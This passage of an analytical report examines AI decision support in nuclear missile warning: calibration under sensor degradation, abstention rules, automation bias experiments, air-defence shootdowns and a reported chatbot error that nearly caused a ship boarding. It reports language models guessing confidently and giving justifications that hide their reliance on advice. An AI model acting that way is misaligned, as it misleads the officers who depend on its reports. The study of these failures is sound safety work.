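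Repeated measurements can also weaken the guarantee. With data on jet engine wear, Lawal and colleagues found that coverage fell by one to six points when they calibrated on individual readings rather than whole engines, even without any shift. Readings from one engine are too similar to count as separate cases, and so are a thousand radar scans from one solar storm. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 separate past examples, or more than 2,700 years of data if each quiet day counts as one. No rate of missed attacks can be guaranteed, because there are no past examples of real attacks.

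Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to changing conditions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used a version that adjusts its ranges based on past errors. This restored coverage under severe shift but made the answers much less informative. The method also needs prompt feedback on which answers were wrong, which a commander assessing a first strike will not have. Lawal and colleagues tested another version, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one and abstains when there are too few. Under the hardest shifts it abstained on 85 per cent of cases on average. On the concrete problem it answered three per cent of cases, and its ranges contained the true value in 67 per cent of those.

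No such correction works for a sensor that receives nothing usable. *SCORE* (2026), a study of flight through enclosed spaces in poor visibility, points out that no finite safety margin can certify a region that a blinded sensor cannot observe. Other sensors have to cover that region.

Software also cannot rely on its own confidence to decide when to abstain. Lehmann and colleagues discarded the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence, which should have made the rest more accurate. This helped less as the images got worse, and eventually not at all. For some models, the remaining answers even became slightly less accurate. This happened because many of the errors had high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of shift in a model's internal representations instead. For missile warning, the sensor states and independent solar measurements described earlier are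 a more direct test.

### Language models still guess

Software that uses a language model to combine reports or explain an alert has a further problem, because many leading models give an answer even when they don't know it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model can answer or admit that it does not know. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained.

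Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, found in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In September 2026, the firm reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra still guessed on about half of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

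These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly and had a rate of 51 per cent would be wrong on about 15 per cent of all questions and abstain on the other 15. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show ability. The test therefore rewards correct answers as well as penalising bad guesses, according to the benchmark's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

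Artificial Analysis attributes part of the guessing to tests that give marks for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. On such a test, even a guess with a five per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost as many marks as a right one gained, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Training can also improve models' stated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) reports better calibration on two sets of questions unlike its training data, though clear errors remained. These tests measure recall of facts, not interpretation of radar data, but a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with guesses might also supply a plausible reason for a radar's silence when the record contains none.

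### Probability and the evidence behind it

An officer who hears "90 per cent confidence" may take it as the chance of an attack or as a judgement about the data. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for American intelligence agencies, uses "likelihood" for the chance of the event and "confidence" for the strength of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. A one per cent chance of attack might rest on several working sensors or on a guess about shared faults, and only the confidence level would differ. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a combination that senior readers had found confusing, according to a National Intelligence University paper.

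The standard also requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name what would change their judgement. Both requirements suit warning software. However, the software needs to use numbers instead of the standard's scale of words, because most of the important differences in missile warning lie near or below the bottom of that scale. The lowest term, "almost no chance", starts at one per cent, whereas the estimates in the two-sensor example ran from 0.2 to 8 per cent, depending on how many false alarms had a shared cause.

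Probability words are unreliable even in the middle of the scale. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20 per cent chance of an attack to an 80 per cent chance. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people reading the probability words in climate change reports gave estimates closer to 50 per cent than intended, even when a table of definitions was available. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning.

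Stating uncertainty may reduce trust in the system only slightly. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found a small loss of trust when they added uncertainty to facts such as unemployment figures, mostly when they expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. The evidence on machine confidence scores is more mixed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often when its score was high, but their final decisions did not become more accurate. Relying on the score in this way would lead people towards an error whenever a high score was wrong. These experiments tested members of the public who did not have to decide within minutes, so they are only a rough guide to how a duty officer would react.

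### Two messages about the same alarms

A program that assumes independent errors might report the two alarms from the earlier example like this:

> ATTACK CONFIRMED BY 2 OF 2 SENSORS. CONFIDENCE 49%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the message is misleading. "Confirmed" implies that the sensors checked each other, and "confidence" could refer to the attack or to the data. No reader could discover that the figure depends on a prior of one in a million. A better report would take longer to read, though still well under two minutes:

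> The infrared satellite and radar A both report a missile heading for North America. The probability of an attack is between 0.2 and 8 per cent. This estimate starts from a peacetime prior of one in a million and includes no intelligence about a crisis. Confidence in the evidence is low because both reports passed through central computer 1, and nobody has confirmed that its test mode is off. Radar B does not use computer 1, and the missile should come into its view at 14:27. If radar B detects the missile, the probability of an attack rises to between 66 and 99 per cent. If radar B is working normally and detects nothing, the probability falls below 0.1 per cent. If computer 1 is in test mode, this estimate no longer applies.

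The range comes from assuming that between 1 and 50 per cent of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause. It is not a statistical margin of error, and its midpoint has no special meaning. The figures for radar B assume that it is as accurate as the other sensors and shares no faults with them. If the two radars ran the same site software, a detection by radar B would deserve less weight.

Stating the prior lets officers see that they have not yet counted the political situation. Naming radar B and a time gives them something to do besides argue about the number. If a commander wants only one line, the system can give the first sentence and the range, but it should never give the range without the suspected shared cause.

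### A rule for abstaining

The textbook rule is to abstain when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of not answering. This requires a reliable probability of being wrong, which is what the software lacks when its data are degraded. The decision should therefore depend mainly on facts from outside the model. The software should withhold a single attack probability in any of these situations:

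- No sensor that should have the missile in view is sending fresh, valid data.
- Conditions such as receiver noise are outside those in which engineers tested the software's calibration.
- A known fault or a running test could have produced every report, and nobody can put limits on how likely that is.
- The range of estimates is so wide that officers would act differently at its two ends.

The last condition depends on the prior as well as the sensors. In peacetime, the two alarms imply a probability of attack between 0.2 and 8 per cent. That range is wide, but an attack is unlikely even at the top of it. With the crisis prior of one in ten thousand, the same alarms imply 16 to 90 per cent. In that case the software should show both ends of the range, with the assumption behind each, and no figure in between.

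The software should abstain only from the questions a given sensor can't answer reliably, not from all work, since solar storms are too common for it to stop during each one. A radar that estimates the landing point poorly may still be good enough to show that an object exists. A "cannot assess" message should include the reason and the time of the next useful reading. Developers should publish how often the software abstains together with how often it is right when it answers, because either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

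Operators also need the option to give no estimate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the June 1980 alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He suggests that a checklist option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. The officers' checklist had no such option, and they apparently did not feel able to invent one.

In software, this could be a control that marks a source as distrusted, removes it from the combined estimate and alerts the other command posts. The software must not treat this as a report of "no attack", because an officer who rejects the evidence has not ruled out an attack. Podvig also warns that telephoning a higher command may not settle the matter if the display comes from an AI system that the higher command does not understand either. The control would therefore be of limited use without sensor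 data that bypass the software.

### Does abstention fail leaders when they most need help?

One objection is that software designed this way will abstain most often during a crisis or an attack on the sensors, when leaders most want an answer. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An adversary could also jam a radar to make the software abstain.

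A probability estimate does not always help the user. Under the heaviest cloud, the satellite image classifiers were right 15 per cent of the time and still overconfident, so a user would have done better without their scores. Software that withholds a probability can still report which sensors work, what they have detected and when the next one will have a view. If jamming causes the software to give no estimate, the jamming still appears on the screen, and officers have to explain it.

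Lacking an estimate matters less when leaders can wait for more evidence. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet procedure that normally let them wait. On a warning, leaders could send a preliminary command that made it technically possible to transmit a launch order, but they would normally wait for confirmation before ordering a launch. That confirmation was usually the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a missile launch, although Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain. Under such a doctrine, a statement that the data are unreliable bears directly on the decision to use nuclear weapons.

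The objection applies most strongly to a government that plans to launch its land-based missiles before they are hit. If the software gives no estimate in the eight or so minutes available, the president may have to choose between launching on a guess and losing missiles to a real attack. Advisers would make their own estimates, which the tension of the crisis could distort, and no published experiment shows whether leaders decide better with a poor estimate or with none. This is a good reason to prefer a conditional answer, such as "16 per cent if half of false alarms have a shared cause, 90 per cent if one in a hundred do", wherever engineers can defend the limits of the assumed range. Where they cannot, a figure would give the president no more information than an abstention and would be harder to ignore.

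## Do people follow the machine when its data are bad?

People often do not notice when a machine's estimate is bad. A bad estimate does little harm if officers notice the problem, and a careful statement of uncertainty helps only if they pay attention to it. Automation bias takes two forms: acting on a machine's wrong advice despite contradictory evidence (an error of commission) and failing to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's sound advice in favour of one's own judgement.

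In missile warning, officers might begin preparing for retaliation because of a false track, overlook a real missile because a filter deleted its track, or dismiss a correct warning because the last few were false.

### Pilots, doctors and wrong advice

The early evidence came from flight simulators. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews experiments in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments and other available evidence. In the same research programme, pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so when they received one in the simulator. Observing how officers respond to a doubtful warning is therefore more reliable than asking them whether they would trust it.

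More automation also led pilots to pay less attention to the main flight instruments, even though it improved their flying and reduced their mental workload. Errors of omission begin with this kind of inattention. Stein adds that when a program reports nothing, people treat that as informative even if it reflects only the limits of what the program can detect. An officer who has stopped looking at the radar's own data will not discover that solar noise has cut its range.

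Adding more people may not help. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. The reason may be that people, like sensors with a shared fault, can make the same mistake together. Suppose each of three officers has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a false warning. If they judge independently, all three will accept it 2.7 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same screen, all three could accept it close to 30 per cent of the time.

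Medicine has the largest body of controlled research. Across several studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after receiving automated advice. In a large randomised study, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, an AI that was faulty in fewer than about a fifth of cases would still improve average accuracy. That would be a good trade-off for a hospital whose AI errors were scattered, but a much worse one for missile warning, where the errors would occur together during a solar storm or an attack on the sensors.

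In the same study, biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when an explanation was attached, and the improvement over biased AI without one was too small to be statistically significant. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirement that its synthesis engine show its reasoning may therefore help investigators afterwards more than it helps an officer reject a false alert.

### A false 67 per cent in a simulated nuclear crisis

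The experiment most similar to real nuclear warning work involved 113 people and began as an undergraduate thesis. Each participant worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators of varying seriousness. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

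Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators. They believed it came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its content. In one group, the AI was reliable in all four of these crises. In the other, it failed once, giving a low-risk crisis a plainly unreasonable high-risk rating.

The test came in the fifth crisis, when the indicators did not look especially dangerous but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

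| Group | Chose to strike | People, worked out from the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI wrong in one of the first four crises | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

People with a previously reliable AI were more than three times as likely to strike as people with no AI, although both groups saw the same indicators. They also raised their estimates of the chance of a launch. A single earlier failure removed the effect.

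The reliable-AI group and the group without AI differed by eight people out of 35. With groups this small, a standard calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and all the results came from one test scenario. A survey also lacks the fear, fatigue and responsibility of a real crisis, which could make people either more careful or more dependent on the machine.

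A more basic gap is that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. People might have been just as willing to follow a confident human analyst who had been right four times. In that case the experiment would have measured deference to advisers in general, and replacing the AI with a person would not solve the problem.

Four good results also gave participants only weak grounds for trusting the AI over indicators that they could read for themselves. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of being right four times in a row, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time still has a 24 per cent chance. Real warning crews would have seen months or years of good results, which would justify more trust in ordinary conditions but would provide little evidence of how the AI would perform during a rare failure.

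The test crisis contained only a false warning, so the strike rates do not measure whether people who had seen the AI fail earlier would also have dismissed a correct one. Some may have learned to recognise a bad assessment, and others may simply have started ignoring the AI. The effect of the earlier failure may therefore be less encouraging for training than it looks.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now far out of date, were run through the same crises ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither chose to strike in the test crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 chose to strike nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its justification did not mention the AI's advice. Having one language model review another's warning may therefore add less protection than it seems, and the reviewer's stated reasons may not show that it relied on the warning.

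### What West Point cadets did

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants also learned either that the adviser had "undergone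 extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that testing was still going on.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice scores.

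The adjustment matters because the two groups differed in skill. In practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, little better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment, so skill at the task probably does not explain all of it.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. They conclude that people were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

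That conclusion is doubtful. The method counts participants as following advice only if they switch to it, and is meant to cover rounds in which the AI contradicted their first answer. But the analysis seems to include all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and had AI advice in 44 per cent of all rounds, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516. For the public, the same arithmetic gives about 1,580, and the analysis includes 1,592. If rounds with agreement were included, the analysis counted a cadet who was right at first, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer as rejecting good advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could then be far lower than 44 per cent. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because nobody can switch to an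 answer they have already given.

Cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told testing was unfinished. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

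Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to performance. Accurate descriptions will better protect officers who respond this way, but a supplier that exaggerates its testing will mislead them more easily.

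### Why the two experiments differ

| | Nuclear crisis experiment | Cadet experiment |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice arrived | With the evidence, before any answer | After a first answer |
| Reason to trust the AI | A record of good results | A sentence about its testing |
| How to check the advice | Weigh 25 indicators | Compare three visible features |
| Human adviser for comparison | No | Yes |
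| Error measured | Striking after a false warning | Changing to a wrong identification |

The results are compatible. People in the nuclear experiment had seen the AI succeed and then faced a question with no clear answer. The cadets had no such record and could often see that the advice was wrong. They had also committed to an answer before the advice arrived. Any of these differences, or the cadets' training, could have reduced their errors, and comparing the experiments cannot separate their effects.

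Missile warning combines features of both. Its crews are trained, like the cadets, but they would also have long experience of software that is nearly always right about the launches they see every day, which is a known danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer also cannot check whether an attack is real by looking at it. The nearest equivalent is to check sensor data that bypass the software, so an officer without such data is in much the same position as the participants in the nuclear experiment.

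The cadet experiment did not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could revise an answer. Those errors may be the more important kind for a system that filters out false tracks before anyone sees them.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg

Two American shootdowns went wrong in opposite ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the air defence systems involved, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, which have very similar automatic functions. Both can identify a target and fire at it without human action, or leave the decision to fire to an operator.

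During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews had learned to react quickly and trust it. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so the human decision added almost no check.

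The Navy had taught its crews to rely more on their own judgment. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew seem to have given their expectations more weight than the data, much as a crisis can raise the prior probability of an attack in missile warning.

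A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may be faulty, and recommends sending aircraft to look. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it tells the crew that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule for missing data applies whether the aircraft did not reply or the equipment could not receive the reply.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning from a mission and shot one down. The crew had identified that jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, a data network that military units use to share tracks, had been down for about three hours during the operation. Observers on the ship thought that all friendly aircraft had landed,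 and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The article describes an "expectation and false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working properly.

Of the three cases, Gettysburg is the closest to a degraded warning network. The crew were mistaken about whether the system was working, so telling them to trust it more or less would not have addressed the problem. A display that marked the two jets as "identity not available" might have prompted another check, whereas "unknown" could describe either a stranger or a friend whose signal was missing.

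Trusting a machine completely can also be right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer does the job more reliably. Engineers can test that one narrow task repeatedly in the same conditions, but software that judges whether a nuclear attack has begun has never been tested on a real one.

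### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI-assisted report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on anonymous sources, and no official has publicly confirmed it.

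According to those sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

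The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described plans for armed personnel to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the planned operation, someone looked more closely at the report and found the error. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at the special operations command, while Ynet and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials.

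One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is an opinion about what China would have done. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

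If the account is right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. The analyst apparently accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot, but the people who prepared the boarding do not seem to have known that they were relying on one, because the report looked like those they normally trusted. They could not discount the chatbot's answer if nothing showed them where it came from. A provenance record stating "cargo identified by chatbot, not checked by a person" would have stayed attached to the claim in the finished report.

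The officials also had time to look again. They could delay acting on a cargo report while somebody read the manifest, though they risked losing the ship. Officials have only minutes to check a missile report, and an intelligence report like this one could also have raised the prior probability of an attack that analysts used to interpret the missile report.

### What reduces the errors

Practice with failures is the best-supported way to reduce automation bias. Stein reports that aviation training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and that training works better when trainees experience deliberate failures than when they only hear that failures are possible. In the nuclear crisis experiment, a single bad assessment lowered the strike rate to that of people without AI, which also suggests that experiencing a failure reduces reliance on the machine. Nobody has shown how long such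 an effect lasts, and a crew that saw one failure in training might regain its confidence in the machine after a year of good results.

Warning crews would need to practise with failures that look believable, such as a realistic track caused by leaked test data or an empty screen when the radar has lost much of its range. A drill in which the AI reports 2,020 missiles teaches people to notice absurd numbers but does not prepare them for these failures.

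Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's advice is promising but less well tested. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or very demanding could increase misplaced trust. The cadets' low error rates fit this view, because they had to answer before receiving advice, but no group received the advice first for comparison.

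In a command post, one officer could record a judgment based on the separate infrared and radar reports before seeing the software's combined estimate. The rest of the crew could see the estimate immediately, so the check would add little delay. It would be much less useful if the reports the officer read had passed through the same faulty computer.

Telling people how reliable a system is has had mixed results. The cadets relied less on an adviser when told it was still being tested, but the public ignored the same information. In the income-prediction experiment described earlier, people followed high-confidence advice more often without making better decisions. A reliability display is therefore likely to work only for people trained to use it, and only if it changes with conditions. For example, the screen should stop describing the system as "extensively tested" when receiver noise exceeds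 the levels tested.

Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. Merely following procedures did not give the same protection. An officer who has reason to doubt a warning also needs permission to act on that doubt. In June 1980, crews doubted their screens but followed the checklist.

Requiring a human decision does much less on its own. Kahn argues that a "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and the Patriot shootdowns support this. Human approval stops 69 per cent of a machine's false warnings if officers accept 31 per cent of them, and 91 per cent if they accept only 9 per cent. These acceptance rates come from one small experiment, but they show why the quality of the human check matters as much as having one.

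### The price of repeated false alarms

Training people to doubt a machine can go too far, and frequent false alarms add to their doubt. In the earlier example, a single alarm from a very good sensor in peacetime is false about 999 times in 1,000. An officer who dismissed every such alarm would almost always be proved right, but would miss the real attack. Learning to dismiss alarms in this way is often called the cry-wolf effect, and Harold Brown worried about it after the alarms of 1980.

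Automatic monitors could make the problem worse, because even a one per cent error rate can mean hundreds of false warnings a day. A crew could not investigate them all and would soon silence or ignore them. Each alarm that officers do take seriously has consequences, such as bomber crews starting their engines or senior officers joining a conference in the middle of the night.

Designers can reduce the number of alarms by showing minor faults as a change in a sensor's state and keeping audible alarms for events that require a decision. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce the number, but the system would miss more attacks. Drills need to include scenarios with real attacks as well as false alarms, because a crew that rejected every alarm would get a perfect score in a drill made up entirely of false alarms. Instructors should count wrongly dismissed warnings as carefully as wrongly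 accepted ones.

Telling officers why an alarm was false also helps, because the words "false alarm" alone can lead them to distrust the whole system. An explanation such as "Radar A reported solar noise as a track while the Sun was in its main beam" gives them a reason to doubt radar A at certain times of day and to keep trusting the infrared satellites.

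## What should it recommend when the sensors cannot be trusted?

When its data are unreliable, warning software should recommend only steps that help officers find out what is happening. It should leave decisions about moving forces or weapons to people. This restriction could delay the response to a real attack, because a doubtful warning may still be true. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how much harm each step would do if there were no attack, and on how much time leaders would lose by checking first.

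### From a telephone call to a launch

| Response | Can officers undo it? | Would an adversary notice? | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check sensors and test switches | Yes | No | Takes seconds to minutes and may settle the question |
| Call another command post | Yes | Very unlikely | Takes a minute or two |
| Call the adversary on a hotline | No forces move, but nobody can withdraw the message | Yes | Takes minutes and may bring an explanation |
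| Disperse aircraft | Yes, if the recall order gets through | Probably | Protects bombers, so leaders can decide later |
| Raise the alert level | Yes, but the adversary may already have reacted | Probably | Makes later steps quicker |
| Launch | No | Yes | Ends the time for deciding |

Checking a sensor or calling another command post takes little effort and stays private, so software can suggest either on the slightest doubt. Deciding whether to suggest a hotline call is harder. A government would probably deny an attack whether or not it had launched one, so a denial is weak evidence. A fact that officers can check, such as the launch notice that never reached the Russian radar operators in 1995, is much more useful. The call also reveals to the other side that the caller's sensors are in trouble.

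Dispersing aircraft is hard to rank as safe or dangerous. It may look like preparation for an attack, but it also protects bombers from being destroyed on the ground, which gives leaders less reason to launch missiles quickly. Officers can reverse it only while their radios work. The solar storm of May 1967 disturbed both the warning radars and the links that would have carried a recall order. Software should therefore stop treating a take-off as reversible when communications are degraded.

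Raising the alert level can be a mistake even when the data are correct. In 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising US readiness. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a declassified report by a presidential advisory board that called his recommendation "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The signs of Soviet activity were real, but the danger was that each side would read the other's precautions as preparations for war.

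### How likely must an attack be?

Decision theory has a simple rule for when to act. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the harm of acting when there is no attack, and M the extra harm of failing to act when there is one. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

A telephone call does almost no harm, so nearly any probability of an attack justifies one. A visible military step needs a higher probability because the adversary may respond to it. Suppose that dispersing bombers before a real attack would avert 5 per cent of the harm of a nuclear war, but that dispersing them when no attack was coming would provoke a war one time in a thousand. Dispersal is then justified only if the probability of an attack is above 0.001 ÷ 0.051, or about 2 per cent. If it would provoke a war one time in a hundred, that threshold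 rises to 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of provoking a war, and it probably changes from one crisis to the next.

For a launch, M is only what a country loses by retaliating later, with fewer weapons, or not at all. It excludes the harm of the attack itself, because launching does not stop the incoming missiles. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of two alarms in a crisis, where the chance of an attack ranged from 16 to 90 per cent depending on how many false alarms had a shared cause.

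| Harm of a mistaken launch (F) compared with M | Threshold for launching | If the chance is 16% | If the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9% | Launch | Launch |
| Equal | 50% | Wait | Launch |
| Ten times | 91% | Wait | Wait |
| A thousand times | 99.9% | Wait | Wait |

In three of the four rows, uncertainty about the sensors doesn't change the answer, because the value judgement alone determines it. People who oppose launching on warning would choose one of the lower rows, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while by waiting the United States would lose some land-based missiles but still have its submarines at sea. Supporters of a prompt option would put a higher value on M, because the missiles in silos might be needed to limit the damage or end the war.

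They can also argue that an enemy expecting a quick response may never attack. The formula leaves out this benefit because it comes from a country's general policy, before any alarm sounds, and a calculation made during one alarm cannot measure it.

Asking people to supply the missing values may not help much. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. Each person was first presented with one nuclear strike that would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support was 31.6 per cent when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this insensitivity to large numbers "psychic numbing". If a twentyfold difference in deaths changes support by only four percentage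 points, people's answers are a poor basis for the ratio of F to M.

Software that recommends a launch above some threshold must contain such a ratio, whether its designers specified it or it came from training. An officer who saw only the recommendation could easily mistake the political judgement behind it for a technical one.

### What waiting is worth, and when it stops helping

Waiting is valuable if better evidence is on its way. Suppose the chance of an attack is 49 per cent after the two alarms in a crisis, and another radar will be able to detect any missile three minutes later. This radar is as accurate as the other sensors and shares no faults with them.

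- If it detects the missile, the chance of an attack rises to 99.9 per cent.
- If it is working normally and detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Leaders who decided immediately would be wrong about half the time, whichever choice they made, while those who waited three minutes and followed the radar would be wrong roughly one time in 200. Waiting would therefore remove nearly all of the error, as long as leaders still had the same options afterward.

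Waiting three minutes for the new radar's data does not help if the data pass through the same faulty computer, because the leaders may become more confident in a mistake.

Each response has its own deadline. Bombers on the ground have minutes to escape. By the earlier estimate, land-based missiles have about eight minutes after radar confirms an attack from Russia. Solar noise can use up some of those minutes by delaying radar detection, so degraded sensors leave less time for checking when it is most needed. Sankaran puts a missile's flight time at between eight and 35 minutes. American missiles need seven minutes after an order to reach high altitude, so an eight-minute flight leaves about one minute for both detection and decision. Submarines at sea have no comparable deadline.

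In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) says American leaders may have less than 20 minutes to decide, while the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of under ten. Higgins argues that AI should give leaders more time for an informed decision, and warns that governments may instead use faster software to justify faster responses. A program that finishes its analysis two minutes sooner helps only if officers use those two minutes to check the analysis.

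### Four ways to design the advice

Suppose again that two sensors report a missile, but both reports come through a computer that may be in test mode. Four designs would each handle this differently.

| Design | What officers would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | The alarms and the state of each sensor | They may overlook a useful check |
| Verification only | "Call the site and confirm that test mode is off. Radar B should have a view at 14:27." | It offers nothing more if the checks settle nothing |
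| Fixed limit | Suggestions up to a level set in advance | Someone must choose the level, and an adversary may learn it |
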